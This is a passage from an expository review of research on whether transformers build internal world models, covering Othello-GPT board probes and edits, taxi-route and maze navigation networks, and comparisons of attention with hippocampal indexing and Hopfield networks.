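Gurnee and colleagues reply that the divisions are not arbitrary, because three crosscoders of different sizes found very similar ranges for the character count. But the design of the dictionary may matter more than its size. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, compared five types of sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B and found that different types divided the space around the weekdays differently. Agreement between crosscoders of one type therefore doesn't show that the network itself is divided into ten units.

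The boundary heads avoid this problem because they are parts of the network, so the researchers could measure their tuning without a dictionary. Each head's attention to the newline peaks at a different distance from the end of the line. Local tuning is therefore better established for the heads, which are compared to boundary cells, than for the features, which are compared to place cells.

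## The board inside networks trained on Othello moves

The state of a board game is harder to track than the number of characters in a line of text. The character count only grows until the line ends, while one move in a board game can change many squares and undo the effect of earlier moves. In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs of their own colour on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour, and all the trapped discs then flip to that colour.

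A written record of a game lists only the squares where the players put their discs. Discs never leave the board, so the list shows which squares are full. It doesn't show who owns each disc, because a disc can change colour many times after a player places it. To find the legal moves, a reader has to work out the board from the whole list.

### Changing the board inside the network

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used Othello to test whether a network that learns only from sequences builds a model of whatever produced them. The idea came from work on chess by Toshniwal and colleagues, who had found that networks trained on lists of moves mostly predict legal moves and seem to keep track of the pieces. They hadn't examined how the networks represent the board.

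Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer with 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four central squares are full from the start). They gave it no information about the rules, the colours or which squares are neighbours. One version learned from championship games and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. In new games, the second version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of 0.02%.

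Li and colleagues then trained probes on the activations to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, getting 20.4% of squares wrong even in the best layer, compared with 26.7% for probes on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes got only 1.7% wrong.

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects that a nonlinear probe is powerful enough to have worked out the board on its own. Results from the untrained network partly address this objection. Its activations also carry some information about the moves, yet nonlinear probes got at least 25% of its squares wrong. But training might have made the moves easier to read without producing a board, so Li and colleagues' intervention is better evidence.

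To flip one disc, they repeatedly adjusted the activation x at the latest move until the probe reported the new colour:

x ← x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's output is from the altered board, and α sets the size of each step. The researchers applied this update in several successive layers, because otherwise later layers partly restored the original disc.

Flipping a disc changes which moves are legal, so the edit should change the network's predictions in a specific way. The researchers compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's N most probable moves, counting as errors the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. The average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average with the edit was 0.06. The network can't have seen games that reached those boards, so it must combine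 the states of individual squares in a way that extends beyond its training. The experiments on Llama-2's world map did not show this kind of inference.

The researchers also flipped each disc in turn to see how much the network's top move depended on it. In the network trained on random games, that move depended mainly on the discs that made it legal.

### Mine and yours

Linear probes failed because Li and colleagues had trained them on the wrong labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead trained probes to predict whether each disc belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). This raised the accuracy of linear probes on the same network from about 75% to 99.6%.

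Two squares in the opening show the difference. At the start, D4 and E5 are black, and D5 and E4 are white (letters are rows, numbers are columns). Black plays C5, which traps D5 between it and E5 and turns D5 black. White replies with C6, which traps D5 diagonally between it and E4 and turns D5 white again.

| Position | Whose turn | D5 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After Black plays C5 | White's | Black, "yours" | Black, "yours" |
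| After White plays C6 | Black's | White, "yours" | Black, "mine" |

Between the two positions D5 changes colour but keeps its label, while E5 keeps its colour but changes its label.

Suppose the network stores a number m for each disc, 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and a number s for the turn, 1 for Black's and −1 for White's. If 1 stands for a black disc and −1 for a white one, the colour is

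c = s × m

A linear probe can only add multiples of s and m, and no such sum gives the right colour in all four combinations. A nonlinear probe can approximate the product. This also explains the linear probes' earlier scores for black and white. About 53% of the squares in the data are empty, so a probe that recognises every empty square and guesses the colour of the rest should be right 53% + 47%/2 = 76.5% of the time, which is close to those scores.

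The linear code makes the board easier to edit. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted moves, compared with 2.72 without the edit. They also removed discs, with an average of 0.02 errors. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) repeated the probes and edits with nearly perfect results.

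Other parts of the network fit this code. Some attention heads attend only to every second move, and so to one player's moves. The network also has directions for the discs that the latest move flipped. Subtracting one shifts the predictions towards those for a board where that disc did not flip. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* reports sparse autoencoder features for a disc's colour and for its stability, which is roughly whether the opponent can still flip it.

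The board doesn't explain all of the network's predictions, however. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough to predict them. Editing the board at this stage still changes the predictions as intended, averaging 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several mechanisms for predicting moves, or that it makes a rough prediction early and refines it using the board.

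### Smaller networks and other language models

A network can also represent the board without using it. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head that predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes recovered the board from this small network about as well as from the first layer of the larger network, where they got 91% of squares right.

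To test whether their networks used the board, the researchers took a position with two possible next moves. They edited the activations after one move to match the board the other move would have produced, then checked whether the predictions changed to match. The edit changed the predictions as expected in a network with four layers and one head, but not in single-layer networks. In a single-layer network, only a linear step remains between the layer and the output. Whether a move is legal depends on combinations of squares, so a linear step can't make much use of the board.

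In the eight-layer network, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, although the probes are about as accurate there as in the other layers. The network has probably already used its representation of the board by that point.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. After training on all the random games, every model had an error rate below 0.1%. Earlier training on ordinary text usually didn't help, and often made the models worse when they had few games to learn from.

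Yuan and Søgaard looked for linear transformations that would align one model's activations with another's, rather than probing for the board. The similarity after alignment ranged from 69% to 97%, which they consider stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. But models can have similar activations for reasons other than a shared representation of the board. The models they compared had trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still predicted illegal moves 27–38% of the time, so their similarity didn't come from accurate knowledge of the rules.

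They also plotted examples in which the vector for a predicted square was closest to that of a neighbouring square. The statistics of the move sequences alone could produce this, much as word statistics place the vectors for "March" and "April" close together.

### A board built from many small rules

None of these experiments explains how the network works out the board. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Lin and colleagues conclude that it probably uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, though they can't rule out that it also has a single compact algorithm. For instance, one neuron responds when the latest move is A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule doesn't depend on whose discs were on those squares, so it can be wrong, and the network needs other rules to correct it.

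In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Singh, Wen and colleagues automated the search for such neurons. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activity from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions about the game. In one of the later layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

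They then chose neurons whose trees described a particular line of discs that makes a move legal, and set them to zero. For squares outside the centre, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions with that line, but in only 0.76% of positions where a different line made the same move legal. The neurons therefore contribute to the predictions as their trees suggest. But in most positions the move kept much more of its probability without them, so the network must have other ways of predicting it.

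A programmer would write the flipping rule once and apply it to every square and direction. Critics think a large collection of separate rules suggests that the network has no coherent model of the game. A commenter on the post by Lin and colleagues replied that such a collection may be close to the best this architecture can do. A transformer applies the same weights to every move in the list, but it has no built-in way to apply them to every square. It also can't replay the game one move at a time, because a game can have 60 moves and the network has only eight layers, as Nanda and colleagues point out.

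This reply convincingly explains why the network has so many rules, and the editing experiments show that the resulting board affects its predictions. However, separate rules may not carry over to new problems as well as a single general rule would.

### Does the board carry over to new tasks?

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with an "inductive bias probe". A linear probe reads a network's activations, whereas an inductive bias probe examines what the network learns from a small amount of new data. If a network understands Othello in terms of boards, it should also rely on the board when it learns a new task about the game.

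For each test, the researchers randomly assigned a label of 0 or 1 to every board. They trained the network further on 100 lists of moves with these labels, and then had it label other lists. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. Let φ(x) be the board that results from the list of moves x, and m(x) the label that the network predicts. The two scores are based on

R = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

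D = P(m(x) ≠ m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

R is high if the network gives the same label to different lists of moves that lead to the same board. D is high if it distinguishes different boards. The researchers rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

A transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for R and 0.62 for D, although 99.9% of its top predictions were legal moves. A transformer that started the labelling tasks without this training scored 0.71 for R and 0.84 for D. By these measures, learning to predict moves didn't make the network rely more on the board, and it made the network worse at telling boards apart.

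The trained network was especially likely to confuse two boards that had the same legal moves. D was 0.46 for these pairs, compared with 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. In a related experiment, the researchers trained networks further to output the whole board. The output was often wrong, but the wrong boards frequently allowed the correct set of moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks group boards by their legal next moves and often recover only as much of the board as they need to predict those moves.

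The researchers also tried a much simpler world, a row of positions where each token is a step left, a step right or a pause. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares this to a frog that calls out its jumps between lily pads. Finding the frog only requires adding up its movements, as in path integration. But with five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 for R and 0.68 for D, lower than the recurrent and state-space networks trained on the same sequences.

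Their main example is planetary motion. A transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force of gravity and looked for a formula that fitted its predictions. They got a different, meaningless formula for each sample of solar systems. When they applied the same procedure to a simple model given the true masses, positions and velocities, they got Newton's law.

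Defenders of the world-model reading could reply that even a learner with a perfect copy of the board would have a lowered D. Because the labels are random, two boards that differ by a single disc may have different labels, but a learner with only 100 examples would still tend to give similar boards the same label. Boards with the same legal moves probably have more discs in common, so this tendency could explain part of the gap between the two kinds of pairs. It can't explain the low value of R, because a learner that used only the board would always give the same board the same label.

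The paper's own results on more natural tasks also support the defenders' view. When the task was to say which colour had more discs, a transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that had not. When it was to say whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half, the figures were 96.5% and 85.5%. Vafa and colleagues use these tasks to show that networks with better scores on their probe adapt better. But the gains over untrained networks suggest that the networks also learned something reusable about the board from predicting moves.

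The inductive bias probe's results are consistent with the editing experiments, because a network can use its representation of the board to predict moves and still rely on other information when it learns something new. Together, the results suggest that Othello-GPT has a working model of the board for the task it was trained on, but they are weaker evidence that this model is general.

### How the board compares with hippocampal maps

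Neuroscientists distinguish between self-centred codes, which give the positions of things relative to the animal, and world-centred codes, which stay the same when the animal turns. Place cells that fire whichever way a rat faces are world-centred. Othello-GPT's code is world-centred for location, because the network has separate directions for each square and C5 is the same square for both players. It is relative to the player only for ownership, since every label switches between "mine" and "yours" when the turn passes to the other player, much as everything on a rat's left is on its right after it turns around.

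The relative code is useful because the rules for Black and White are identical when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours", so the network can use one set of rules for both players. This is a limited form of separating structure from content.

Tolman's rats used what they knew about a maze to reach food or water, but the version of Othello-GPT in most of these experiments learned from random games and has no goal. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a network that does have one, the transformer in the leading chess program Leela Chess Zero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, they found that it represents good future moves and relies on these representations to choose its move in some positions. This is closer to planning with a map, but Leela receives the board as input, with one token for each square, so it doesn't have to infer the board from a list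 of moves.

Othello-GPT also differs from a rat in that it encounters only one environment. Every game uses the same 64 squares with the same names, so these experiments can't test for anything like remapping. When an animal enters a new room, its place cells remap while its grid cells keep their relations to one another. An equivalent network would reuse its representation of rows, columns and diagonals on a new board. There is only weak evidence that Othello-GPT represents this geometry separately from the individual squares. When Li and colleagues plotted the weights of their probes, the squares formed a rough grid, but an untrained network also produced a jumbled version of the grid.

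If the network's rules are tied to particular squares, it would probably have to relearn most of those rules for a new board. An experimenter could test this by shuffling the names of the squares and training the network on games written with the new names. A network with a reusable representation of the board's geometry should learn the new names much faster than an untrained network.

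## Networks trained on routes through streets, grids and mazes

A detour test can distinguish Tolman's strip maps from his comprehensive maps, because only a comprehensive map shows another route. Most of the Othello experiments can't include such a test, because their networks had no goal to reach. Researchers have also trained transformers on routes through streets, grids and mazes, where they can force a detour and check whether the network still reaches its destination.

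### Taxi rides through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues, some of whom later developed the inductive bias probe, trained transformers on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan. The street map has 4,580 junctions and 9,846 street segments. Each training sequence names the start and the destination, then lists compass directions until the taxi arrives. The transformers never receive the map, so they have to infer from the directions which junction the taxi has reached.

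The researchers made three sets of routes: shortest paths between real pick-up and drop-off points, shortest paths with random delays on each street to imitate traffic, and random walks. Networks trained on each set predicted a legal next turn almost every time. For new pairs of start and destination, 96–99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths without delays were the shortest possible. A linear probe identified the taxi's current junction at least 91% of the time.

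### Two measures on a block with four junctions

A network's ability to predict legal next turns is weak evidence that it has learned a map. For example, a block could have a junction at each corner and two-way streets along its north, east and south sides, but no street along the west.

| Junction | Corner | Legal turns |
|---|---|---|
| A | North-west | East |
| B | North-east | West, south |
| C | South-east | West, north |
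| D | South-west | East |

A network that recorded only which side of the block the taxi was on could predict "east" on the west side and "west" on the east side. It would never make an illegal turn, even though it couldn't distinguish A from D or B from C.

Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at longer continuations. They counted a continuation as accepted if the network gave every step in it a probability above 0.01. Their first measure, sequence compression, tests whether the network treats two routes to the same place alike. For example, a taxi that starts at B and goes south and then west ends at D, and so does one that starts at D and goes east and then west, so the same continuations are legal after both routes. They generated 30 continuations after one route and checked whether the network accepted them after the other, counting any rejection as a failure.

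The second measure, sequence distinction, tests whether the network tells different places apart. From A and from D the only legal turn is east, but "east, south" is legal only from A. The researchers considered continuations of up to five steps. Within that limit, the shortest ones that separate A from D are "east, south" and "east, west, east, south". Recall is the share of these that the network accepts after a route to A and rejects after a route to D. If it gets the first right but rejects the second after both routes, recall is 1/2. Precision is the share of the continuations by which the network separates A from D that are correct. If the network also accepts "south" after the route to A but not after the route to D, as if there were a street on the west side, it separates them by "south" and "east, south". Only the second is correct, so precision is also 1/2.

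The table gives these scores for the three Manhattan networks, along with the share of routes that were valid when the researchers forced detours. At each turn, with a set probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall | Valid, no detours | Valid, 1% detours | Valid, 10% | Valid, 75% |
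|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The shortest paths average about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of the routes should include one. About a third of the routes failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail. In Tolman's terms, the first two networks behave as if they had a great many strip maps. The random-walk network is far more robust, but it still failed the compression test for half the places. When each detour forced the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability, the share of its routes that were valid fell to 51% at a 75% detour rate.

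The researchers reconstructed the map implied by this network's routes by having it generate 6,400 routes between randomly chosen junctions. They used real streets wherever a route was legal and added a false one, up to half a mile long, only where it wasn't. The resulting map has streets that run east but are labelled "north-west", and flyovers that cross above other streets. The researchers also drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate as the network's, and it was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network's map is incoherent.

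### Is the map wrong, or the position on it?

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk network's activations and came to a different conclusion. They averaged the activations at each junction and subtracted the overall average to get one direction in activation space per junction. With these directions, they could identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of the junctions.

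The researchers then tested whether the network uses these directions. When the taxi was one turn from its destination, they swapped the direction for its junction with the direction for another junction, from which a different turn would reach the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then made the correct turn from the new junction. It never made that turn without the edit, and it did so in 8% of cases when they used the directions of random junctions. The network also represents streets. For 76.6% of streets, when the researchers inserted the direction for a junction and gave the network a turn, the direction for the correct next junction grew most.

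The network keeps a running estimate of where the taxi is. Erasing its activations for recent positions made the current junction harder to decode, while erasing the past moves did not. This is closer to path integration than Claude's character count is, because attention heads estimate that count again at each token. But the network may find the next junction by following a learned street rather than by adding a movement to a pair of coordinates. A probe can recover latitude and longitude from the junction directions with an R² of 0.988, but Beckmann and colleagues haven't shown that the network uses these coordinates.

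A separate circular code represents the direction from the taxi to its destination. Fixing it on north or south made the taxi head that way. When it was removed, the taxi still made legal turns but had difficulty reaching distant destinations. The sunburst maze was meant to test whether rats know the direction to a goal in this way. The networks trained on shortest paths have a similar direction code even though they represent junctions and streets poorly, so a rat that picks the path pointing at the food might also lack a map of the space between itself and the food.

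Beckmann and colleagues blame the false streets on crowding. The network packs thousands of junctions into a few hundred dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap. When the taxi has made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 turns from its destination, the signal for its position becomes much weaker, and the direction for another junction can become the most active. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at that junction but not at the real one. Positions that meet both conditions make up only 0.1% of positions in training, but 5.4% in the researchers' version of the map-drawing test. After mistaking its position, the network may also keep choosing turns as if it were at the wrong junction. One such mistake could therefore create more false streets than one random error in a correct route, which would weaken the comparison that Vafa and colleagues relied on.

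When the Manhattan network confuses two junctions, the mistake is usually harmless, because the network represents junctions that have the same legal turns with similar directions. Othello networks also group boards by their legal moves, which seemed to show that they had recovered only part of the board. The Manhattan network groups junctions in this way but also keeps an accurate record of individual junctions.

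This work also makes the compression measure look less decisive. In all 146 pairs of routes, the network's activations gave the correct shared junction after both routes, including in the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. When the researchers kept the routes but moved the destination further away, compression fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The measure seems to depend heavily on how hard the rest of the journey is.

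This is a good defence of the random-walk network's map, but it doesn't explain all of the network's failures. Strengthening the correct position after every move raised compression only from 0.52 to 0.69, and success with detours from 63% to 72%. The defence also doesn't work for the other networks. In the one trained on plain shortest paths, only 12.7% of junctions reached 90% accuracy. Vafa and colleagues' probe had done much better on that network, perhaps because it counted every position on the test routes, which gave busy junctions more weight.

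### Foraging and shortest paths on small grids

The Manhattan networks learned one city over a whole training run. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) instead trained GPT-2 models on a million four-by-four grids. The 16 places in each grid had new two-letter names, so a network had to learn which name went where from the walk it was given.

The foraging model learned to predict every step of random walks 120 steps long. A second model read a walk that visited all 16 places once, then had to produce the shortest path between two of them. The researchers made a third model by training the second further, with random walks of 10 to 50 steps instead of the complete walks.

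One test asks for something close to a shortcut. The foraging model reads a walk such as "aa north bb west cc south dd east" and has to name the next place. The four movements cancel out:

(0, 1) + (−1, 0) + (0, −1) + (1, 0) = (0, 0)

The taxi networks had seen every street many times, but here the walk has never gone from dd to aa and the names are new, so the model has to infer the link instead of recalling it. The foraging model completes such loops, and it predicted 98.3% of steps correctly on five-by-five grids, which were larger than any in its training. It seems to rely on a map only after seeing enough of the grid. After two or three steps, it was always right, largely because it favoured a return to the previous place. Accuracy dropped to 71% at around 11 steps and rose above 96% after 30.

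Baumgartner and colleagues looked for where the model combines the movements by setting its activations for all the earlier direction words to zero, one layer at a time. On loops of 4 to 12 steps, this reduced accuracy to nearly zero in the early layers but had no effect from layer 8 onwards, so the model must have moved the information into other activations by then. A linear probe for the coordinates of each place also did best at layer 8, with an R² of 0.93, and the directions it found for the two axes were almost perpendicular.

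In the shortest-path models, accuracy recovered gradually from layer to layer, with no such jump. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that these models keep working from the directions along the path and never form a separate map. The third model still worked this way after extra training on random walks. But the researchers tested the foraging model on loops and the other two on shortest paths, so the task may explain part of the difference.

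The models differ more clearly in how well they generalise. The second model was perfect on its own task, but it scored zero on walks of any length other than 16, and 3.6% on paths straight across a five-by-five grid. The third scored 78% on those paths. The foraging model generalised best, but it never had to reach a goal, and the researchers don't report whether it could use its map to plan a route.

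### Mazes described in text

In maze studies, the network usually receives the layout. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, gave transformers a list of a maze's open passages in random order, along with a start and a target, and trained them to write out the path. The task is closer to planning over a graph described in a prompt than to exploring, so it tests whether a network uses a map, not whether it can build one from experience.

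Linear probes recovered the walls of the maze with more than 90% accuracy from the best network's activation at a single token. Yet only 84% of the network's routes on six-by-six mazes reached the target without crossing a wall, though 99% reached it. Another network, trained only on mazes without forks, where routes rarely involve a choice, formed no clear linear map. On mazes with forks, 95% of its routes reached the target and 38% crossed no walls.

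Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, ran the interventions that study lacked on two better networks, which solved 97% and 94% of mazes. They used sparse autoencoders to find features for individual passages. Switching on the feature for a nonexistent passage could make the network route its path through it. Switching off the feature for a real passage worked less well. One network failed on any list with more passages than it had seen in training. Adding an extra passage by switching on its feature still changed that network's route as intended in 35% of cases, so its map could hold more passages than it could read from a list.

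### What training has to contain

In both the Manhattan and grid studies, random walks were better training data than shortest paths, and the training loss may explain why. If a random walker is equally likely to take either of two legal turns, a network reaches the lowest possible loss, log 2 ≈ 0.69, only by giving each turn a probability of 1/2 and all other turns zero. It therefore has to learn exactly which streets leave the junction. On shortest paths, usually only one turn is correct for each destination, and a network can predict it without learning about the streets the path doesn't take.

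Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, while the one trained on random games scored 0.98. When random legal moves replaced 10% of each network's moves, 5% of games stayed legal for the network trained on championship games, compared with 97% for the one trained on random games.

The amount of training data alone can't explain the incoherent maps. The random walks contained 4.7 billion tokens, the shortest paths with traffic 1.7 billion, and the plain shortest paths 120 million. But the network trained on shortest paths with traffic went through its data five times, so it processed more text than the random-walk network, which went through its own data once. It still did no better than the network trained on plain shortest paths.

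The random-walk network does improve with more training. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a somewhat different transformer on the same walks for six passes. Its compression score was 0.65, and 85% of its routes stayed valid with 75% detours. When they also trained the network to predict its own next activation, which depends on the next junction, these figures rose to 0.71 and 95%. The original study therefore underestimated how much a network can learn from this kind of data, but even the better network's compression score was well below perfect.

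*Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (2026) reports that planning improved with longer random walks and wider coverage, and that a larger maze needed more of both. But exploring a maze doesn't guarantee that a network will form a map of it. In *Remember Where You Walk* (2026), several types of network for controlling legged robots explored 65–83% of a maze, but only the one with a built-in spatial memory formed a significantly more accurate picture of the maze as it explored.

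Rats also learn from exploring without a goal, as Blodgett's did before they found food in the maze. Those rats needed far less experience than the Manhattan network, whose training walks cover each street segment about 450,000 times on average. The foraging model is a better comparison because it learned slowly from a million grids, then needed only about 30 steps to find its way around a new one. An animal may have a similar advantage if Pezzulo and colleagues are right about how much circuitry it starts with. The foraging model also attaches new names to a familiar layout, which is somewhat like remapping. But Baumgartner and colleagues found coordinates and, in the last layers, clusters of places with the same legal moves. They don't report units that fire like place cells or grid cells.

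Both rats and networks need experience of how places connect. Rats needed it before their grid cells distinguished two identical boxes. Networks trained on shortest paths rarely get it, because their training data seldom includes several different routes to the same junction.

People's mental maps are distorted too, as the common mistake about Reno and San Diego shows. A badly distorted map can still be useful if it shows correctly what connects to what, as a metro map does. False streets are more serious because they change the connections. But if Beckmann and colleagues are right, many false streets appear because a network loses track of its position on a good map, which also happens to people. To compare the two fairly, researchers would need to ask human drivers for directions from memory, force the same detours on them, and draw the map that their answers imply.

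## Attention as a key-value memory and the hippocampus as an index

The foraging model could navigate a grid of unfamiliar names because the whole walk was in its prompt, where its attention heads could look up earlier steps. A key-value memory finds values by matching queries with keys, as attention does. Long before transformers, neuroscientists proposed that the brain does something similar, with the hippocampus holding an index to memories and the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, holding their content. Part of the comparison is exact, because one step of attention is mathematically the same as one step of recall in a modern version of the Hopfield network, a standard model of memory.

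### The hippocampus as an index

Teyler and DiScenna proposed hippocampal indexing theory in 1986, and Teyler and Rudy reviewed it in 2007. Suppose someone eats a peach on a ferry while a gull screams. Different areas of neocortex respond to the taste, the deck and the noise. According to the theory, a small group of hippocampal neurons active at that moment strengthens its connections with all the active cortical neurons. Later, a gull's scream alone may reactivate the hippocampal group, which then reactivates the rest of the cortical pattern, and the person remembers the peach.

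*Temporal Flexibility of Systems Consolidation and the Synaptic Occupancy/Reset Theory (SORT)* gives a reason to expect the hippocampus to store pointers instead of copies. It has too few neurons to hold a full record of every experience, but they are densely interconnected, so part of a pattern can quickly activate the whole. Rolls doubts that the primate hippocampus is mainly a map, but he agrees that it completes patterns in this way. He assigns this step to the hippocampal region CA3, and argues that the return pathways to the neocortex can recall as many events as the hippocampus can store.

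The best evidence comes from interventions. Researchers can label the neurons that are active while an animal learns something, called engram neurons, and later switch them on or off. *Engram neurons* cites experiments in which silencing these neurons in the hippocampus kept their cortical partners from reactivating and suppressed recall. Recordings from chickadees, which hide food and return for it, show what an index might look like. *Barcode activity in a recurrent network model of the hippocampus* describes barcode-like patterns of hippocampal activity that appear when a bird forms a memory. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) adds that the patterns are unique to each item, even when a bird hides several in one place, and that they return when the bird retrieves the memory. Place cells alone would give the same code for every item in that place.

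In the strict version of the theory, described in *The Quest for the Hippocampal Memory Engram*, the index holds no information about the experience, much as a shelf number reveals nothing about a book's plot. Place cells are a problem for this version because researchers can read an animal's location from their activity. In *The Hippocampal Engram as a Memory Index*, Tanaka and McHugh (2018) try to reconcile the theory with place cells. They report that neurons expressing c-Fos, a gene that marks recent activity, reliably reflect which environment the animal is in.

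Brain imaging in people raises a similar difficulty. *Detailed Episodic Memory Depends on Concurrent Reactivation of Basic Visual Features* links accurate visual memory to simultaneous reactivation in the hippocampus and the early visual cortex. This supports indexing, because a link with the hippocampus alone would have suggested that the whole memory was there. But basic visual features were also found in the hippocampus, which should contain none if it is purely an index.

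It is also unclear how long the brain needs the index. During consolidation, connections between cortical neurons strengthen, and a memory may depend less on the hippocampus. *Competitive Trace Theory* describes experiments by Goshen and colleagues in which briefly silencing CA1, another hippocampal region, blocked recall of memories several weeks old. When the silencing lasted longer, the memories could be recalled without CA1, so the brain seems to have another way to retrieve their content. According to *The Medial Prefrontal Cortex and Fear Memory*, researchers still don't know whether indexes disappear after consolidation.

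### From Hopfield networks to attention

John Hopfield's 1982 network recalls a whole pattern from a damaged copy. Each of its d neurons has the value 1 or −1. To store patterns x₁, x₂ and so on, the network sets its connection strengths to

W = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ

Given a cue q, it then computes

q_new = sign(Wq)

where "sign" turns every positive number into 1 and every negative number into −1. Multiplying out Wq shows what the network is doing:

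Wq = Σ (xᵢ·q) xᵢ

The dot product xᵢ·q measures how well pattern i matches the cue, so Wq is a sum of the stored patterns weighted by their similarity to the cue. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, gave the network continuous values and replaced these weights with a softmax:

q_new = Σ pᵢxᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(βxᵢ·q) / Σ exp(βxⱼ·q)

Here β controls how sharply the weights pᵢ are concentrated on the best match. The formula becomes attention under two conditions. The transformer's learned matrices must turn the stored patterns into keys and values and the cue into a query, and β must equal 1/√d, where d is now the number of entries in a key.

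Here are three patterns with eight neurons each, and a cue that is A with its third value flipped:

A = (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1)

B = (1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1)

C = (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1)

q = (1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1)

The cue's dot products with A, B and C are 6, 2 and −2. Hopfield's original network therefore computes 6A + 2B − 2C, which is (6, 10, 2, 6, −6, −2, −10, −6). Taking the sign of each value gives A exactly. The table shows what the softmax version returns at three settings of β. In pattern A, the third and fourth values are both 1.

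| β | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Third value | Fourth value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.472 | 0.316 | 0.212 | 0.37 | −0.06 |
| 0.35 (1/√8) | 0.768 | 0.187 | 0.045 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

At β = 0.1 the result is a blend whose fourth value has the wrong sign, although the sign was correct in the cue. At β = 1 every value is within 0.04 of the corresponding value in A. A transformer's β is fixed, but its learned matrices can stretch the queries and keys, which has the same effect as raising β.

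Attention heads use much of this range. Ramsauer and colleagues counted how many tokens it takes to account for 90% of a head's attention in BERT. Many heads in the lower layers needed more than half of the tokens, while many in the middle layers needed at most one in 32. Much of attention is therefore closer to averaging than to recalling a particular item.

### How many patterns fit

In Hopfield's network, every stored pattern interferes with recall of the others. A random pattern's dot product with the cue is typically about √d, so N patterns together disturb each neuron by about √(Nd), while the correct pattern contributes about d. Recall fails once N exceeds a modest fraction of d, usually estimated at 0.138 if small errors are acceptable.

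The exponential in the softmax gives a good match a far larger advantage, so it takes many more wrong patterns to outweigh it. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that the number of random patterns the network can store grows exponentially with d. For patterns about as long as those in the example, with β = 1 and a failure probability of one in a thousand, their formula guarantees storage of about 11 patterns at d = 75, compared with 10 in the original network. At d = 200, it guarantees about 80,000, compared with 28.

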